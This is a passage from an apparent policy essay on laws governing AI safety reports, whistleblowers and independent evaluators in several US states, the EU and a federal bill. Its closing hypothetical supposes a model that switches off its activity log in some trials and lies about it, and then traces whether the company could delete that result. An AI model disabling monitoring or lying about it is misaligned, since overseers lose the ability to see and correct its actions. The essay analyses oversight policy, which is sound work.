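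Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give monthly updates to the person who reported a problem and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. The section doesn't prevent a company from running this channel through its legal department, the arrangement that Transformer criticised at OpenAI.

California's list of people an employee may tell does not include outside evaluators. Two of the people OpenAI dismissed in October believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with evaluators, and section 1107.1 would not clearly have protected those conversations. Illinois may offer a little more protection. Its general Whistleblower Act covers reports to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, which might include an evaluation firm, as long as that supervisor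 tells the employer. SB 315 also amends that act to forbid retaliation against any employee, not only safety staff, for disclosing a violation of SB 315 in good faith.

The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower section, so employees in New York have to rely on the state's general labour law.

### What the European Union's regulator receives

Developers give the European Union's regulator much more than any of these states requires. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to people or society. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

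A developer that signed the code's safety chapter must give a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, by the time the model goes on the market. The report contains the developer's risk assessment and its reasons for releasing the model. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The developer must also keep documentation of its tests and results for at least ten years after the release, twice as long as the US states require developers to keep redacted information.

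The public gets much less than the regulator, because the developer publishes only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, which is a looser standard than "trade secrets". The code requires companies to tell the regulator more than the American laws do, but lets them tell the public less.

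The code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model for systemic risks. Independent evaluation is not required if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the code's process. It is also not required if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified, but the developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The developer chooses the evaluators and must include their available reports in its own, while respecting confidentiality agreements and leaving the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. That control would be of little use to an evaluator that had already signed away its publication rights.

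Signatories also promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

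### Licensed verification organisations

Some American lawmakers want the government to decide who is qualified to evaluate AI. Independent verification organisations would be private bodies, licensed by the state, that check whether AI systems meet set requirements. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list the laws and bills as of October 2026. In September, California enacted SB 813, which lets organisations apply for official recognition but doesn't require developers to use them. Another new California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

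Connecticut's HB 5222, enacted in May, set up a pilot with up to five organisations. Companies that pass verification can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which gives them a reason to volunteer. This benefit may also increase the pressure on evaluators, because a favourable finding could help a company a great deal in court.

The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as introduced, not passed, in October. The bill would require two kinds of outside review:

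| | Compliance audit | Assessment by a verification organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months |
| How often | Every year | Every six months |
| What the reviewer judges | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Whether the framework, management and safeguards adequately reduce catastrophic risk |
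| Who is eligible | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | An organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed |

The developer would choose its own compliance auditor, as in Illinois. The Commerce Department would require verification organisations to disclose their funding sources and prove their independence from the AI industry. The department's list of rules to write includes no procedure for assigning an organisation to a company, which suggests that developers would choose from the licensed ones. An organisation that wanted repeat business would then still have a reason to be lenient.

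The licence would give the organisation a strong reason to keep bad findings in its reports. The department would have to revoke the licence if models the organisation had verified failed to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, unless the organisation showed that it had reported the weakness and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer had failed to make them. An evaluator that let a company's lawyers cut a bad finding from its report would lose this defence. This may protect the finding better than a promise of editorial independence, though it depends on the department being willing to revoke licences.

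The bill would also require developers to justify redactions and allow the department to set standards for the justifications. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports. The bill grew out of a discussion draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which included whistleblower protections. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft would have overridden some state laws and made verification organisations immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.

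A federal law might let developers stop following parts of the state laws. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law requires substantially equivalent outside audits.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Kalkar and colleagues write that the bill would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence, so a developer could presumably hire any evaluator it liked. Neither account describes who could redact the evaluator's report. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part.

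### Separating payment from choice

Kalkar and colleagues would not let AI companies choose their own evaluators. They compare today's arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to a competitor if they didn't get the top rating. The law would instead require AI companies to pay into a common fund in advance. A separately governed administrator would invite bids, choose the evaluator and pay it for completing stages of the work. A company could object to an evaluator over a conflict of interest or lack of qualifications but could not pick a replacement.

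The evaluator would record its plan before testing, including the evidence it needed, and document any changes. If the company refused access to something, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. If the evidence still didn't arrive, the evaluator could report that it had insufficient evidence, so a company could not pass by withholding records. The company could dispute findings before a panel of other evaluators, and unresolved disputes would stay on the record.

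The full report would go to the company and the body that licenses evaluators, and to a regulator or court where necessary. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. Readers would have more reason to trust the result than they do now, but they might see less of the evidence. The Hugging Face investigators gave the public much more detail than such a statement would, although their terms gave OpenAI far more power. A good law would combine this system's way of choosing evaluators with a right to publish a detailed report.

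The proposal would also take years to set up, because most of the bodies it needs don't exist. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading labs release a model about every two months, and a new round of bids for each release could easily take longer. All four authors belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, and organisations like theirs could receive money from the fund. Their comparison with rating agencies is still good, because AI companies can shop for evaluators in the same way.

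### A deleted test result

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue releases a model in March 2028. The developer's framework treats interference with monitoring as a warning sign of catastrophic risk. The draft system card reports that the model switched off its activity log in 14 of 200 trials and twice lied about it. The company's lawyers warn that a plaintiff could use the result, and the company deletes it on their advice.

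| Rules | Could the company delete the result from its public report? | Who might still find it? |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Not as a redaction, because fear of a lawsuit is not a permitted ground; possibly by omitting it from a summary | The attorney general, if something prompts an investigation |
| Illinois | The same | The auditor the company hires |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, because the public gets only a summary | The AI Office, because the full results belong in the model report |
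| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it | The company would have to justify a redaction | The annual auditor |

The state laws are clearest if the company replaces the result with a reassuring sentence, such as "Our tests found no interference with monitoring," because that is a false statement about catastrophic risk. If the company argued that it acted in good faith by following its lawyers' advice, it would usually give up its privilege over that advice, so the attorney general could read it.

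A company would also break the rules if it blacked out the result and marked the gap, unless it had a permitted reason. Attorney-client privilege wouldn't count as one, because it doesn't forbid a company from publishing its own test results.

It is less clear whether the company may leave the result out without marking a gap. The state laws require a summary of "the results" of its assessments, and a summary that omits the only alarming result arguably does not comply. The company would answer that every summary leaves things out. The five-year retention rule covers information that a developer redacts from a published document. If the result never reached the published version, the company could argue that it had redacted nothing and so had nothing to keep. The laws are therefore stricter about visible redactions than about unmarked omissions, even though readers would not know to ask about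 an omission.

Lawyers could also avoid the problem earlier by commissioning the 200 trials separately, to help them give legal advice. The summaries must cover assessments that the company carried out under its safety framework, and the company could argue that the trials were not part of one.

The Illinois auditor might discover the deletion by comparing the test records with the system card, but only if it asked for the records and the company still had them. The audit report might not appear until months after the model's release. In the EU, the AI Office should receive the result with the model report, and leaving it out would breach the code. The company could also be fined under the AI Act if the omission made its risk assessment inadequate.

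The researcher who ran the trials would know about the deletion long before any auditor did. In California or Illinois, the researcher could report it to the attorney general with legal protection if they had reasonable cause to think the company had broken the law. If the company had only left the result out, the researcher would first have to decide whether that was illegal, and even lawyers might disagree.
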